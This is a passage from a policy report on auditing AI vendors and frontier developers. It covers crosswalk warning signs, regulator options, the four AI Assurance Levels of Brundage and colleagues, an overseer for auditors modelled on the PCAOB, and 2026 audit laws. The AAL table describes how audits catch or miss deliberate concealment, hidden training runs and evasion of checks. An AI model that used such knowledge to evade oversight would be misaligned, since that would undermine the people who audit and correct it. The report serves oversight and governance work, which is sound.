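- *Complementary user-entity controls* are things the customer has to do for the seller's controls to work. If the bank never names the people who may halt the model, the seller can have a clean report and the stop button will still be useless.

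Exceptions are no reason to reject a report. A clearly described failure and repair is good evidence that the auditor looked. Plante Moran says that a "perfect" report "doesn't really exist", which is an exaggeration, since a small company with simple controls may well pass everything. It also advises companies to choose the auditor before the platform, though as an audit firm it has an interest in that advice. It suggests looking up the auditor's latest peer review in the AICPA's database, which a buyer can do for free.

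### Signs of trouble

Some features should make the readers suspicious before they have sampled anything. Each has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% coverage | Both texts are editions of one standard, or the mapper counted every partial link | How many links are full matches, and out of how many requirements |
| No relationship types | The mapper wanted to point readers to related material, or never compared the items closely | Whether the author can give a type and a reason for ten rows |
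| No gaps | The list really is broad, or the mapper attached leftover requirements to a vague control such as "manage risk" | Which control has the most requirements attached to it |
| Identical wording across clients | The clients use the same service, or nobody examined this client | Whether the report has any detail that could be true only of this client |
| Only policies as evidence | The product is new and has no records yet, or nobody does what the policies describe | The latest record of somebody operating the control |

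### What a regulator can do

If 200 banks each spend ten hours checking the same crosswalk, they spend 2,000 hours in total and keep the results to themselves. Two people at a regulator could read all 120 rows in a combined 60 hours and publish what they found.

That is the case for official review, but the work grows with the number of vendors. If 50 vendors each revised a crosswalk twice a year, full review would take 6,000 hours a year, or three to four full-time staff. NIST limits its review by promising to check only its own side of a mapping, so it would not catch errors such as the wrong ISO labels in Microsoft's crosswalk. A regulator could instead publish a single crosswalk. That would take less work, but vendors and auditors would copy any mistakes in it on the regulator's authority.

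Regulators could easily state that no crosswalk is a safe harbour. The US health department already says something similar about private HIPAA certificates. The burden would fall on small companies, which buy mappings partly because they want certainty and can't afford a lawyer for every article.

Official test procedures would do more to prevent dilution. A regulator could specify how to run a stop drill, for instance, and leave the time limit to someone who knows the system. Such procedures need specialists in each sector to write them, and they need regular revision. Even then they can fall short, as New York's bias formula did. A sensible place to start would be the few requirements where a false pass could hurt people.

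Regulators could also require open licences and change logs. An open licence would let a customer who finds a wrong label share the correction. Framework owners would bear the cost of open licensing, and might spend less on mapping if rivals could copy the result. A public change log would cost them much less, and would show buyers when an owner had loosened a control. Making these terms a condition of listing is a mild way to impose them, but the condition has to be enforced. NIST requires the mapped resource to be free to use online, yet it lists crosswalks to several ISO standards, which ISO sells.

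Inspecting auditors is the most expensive option because it needs legal powers and permanent staff, but it also has the best evidence, from the Gujarat pollution experiment. A regulator with little money could start with the safe-harbour statement and the change logs, then inspect a few auditors of the systems that could do the most harm.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for inspecting AI auditors. The plan concerns developers of "frontier" systems, defined as those no more than a year behind the best available. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit.

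| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on one system and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in anything they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
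| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

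Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and the two highest levels no earlier than 2027.

An auditor who only reviewed a compliance dashboard would fall short even of AAL-1, where the auditor runs private tests on the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" for two reasons. Once a measure becomes a target, companies work on the measure instead of the safety it stands for. Standards also take years to revise, while AI can change within months. But if standards are very flexible, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor.

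The proposal is to fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own metrics and widen the scope when they found something, instead of confirming the measures the company had picked. They would also state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and withdraw the finding when those conditions changed. An audit that starts from a vendor's control list does nearly the opposite. The proposed approach relies heavily on the auditor's judgement, so somebody has to check that judgement.

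### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine or remove bad ones.

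One inspection method would be for a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also propose measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The bank's two readers did this with 20 rows.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large developers. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 is 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year but 10% for a start-up with $3 million, so a universal requirement could drive small developers out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for this reason that expectations should match the risk. The concern about small clients isn't wrong, though it is unsurprising because Desai runs the audit firm Schellman and would gain from a larger market.

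Finding auditors with enough expertise is a harder problem. Business groups opposing an audit bill called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and training academics to enlarge the pool of auditors.

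The small number of developers also makes it hard for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent once one client pays 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors of a handful of AI companies may need a higher threshold, which would weaken the safeguard where the clients are most powerful.

The overseer could be captured, and the five questions about who writes, pays for, changes, sees and contests a standard apply to it too. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting it with varied funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members. These measures would make it harder for one company or government to take control, but they may also leave the board dependent on technical staff who used to work for the industry and hope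 to return.

The PCAOB has already faced this danger. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. Some of that information came from former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm. A waiting period before inspectors can join an audit firm would help, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

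The proposal, too, has authors whose organisations could gain work from mandatory audits. Of the 48, two are from AIUC and several are from organisations that evaluate frontier models. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

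### What has changed since January 2026

Governments have moved faster to require audits than to oversee auditors. Illinois enacted the first American state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must commission an audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so an AAL-2 audit could cost more than the first fine for skipping it.

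California passed two laws in September. One sets up a voluntary scheme in which the Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations". The agency has until January 2028 to act, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the other law creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

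An earlier version of the Californian scheme would have had a seven-member commission write the standards. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry, and that their standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the public comment and court review that regulations receive. Legislators gave the work to the agency and its working groups instead. The objection applies more strongly to vendors' control lists, which receive neither public comment nor court review.

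The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, contains the closest match to the proposed overseer. According to the California committee, the draft would have a federal centre license auditors, review their results and suspend those who break the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* covers a separate federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

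The technical side has advanced a little. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a small Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's inner workings and Google couldn't see the questions. AVERI took part without payment. MINT Research reports that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that nobody published a score. The pilot therefore shows that such a test can be run, but a buyer can't learn anything from it about the model's safety.

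Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so two companies could both comply with very different audits.

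Illinois is more specific about the report. The auditor must describe the method and the information reviewed, list any material deviations from the law, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report. A careful buyer would want to know most of this, but the developer only has to publish a high-level summary.

The Illinois law also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist, and Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier audits that were detailed enough to use. Unless a public body writes such criteria before 2028, auditors will have to choose their own, and a private control list will be the easiest to adopt.
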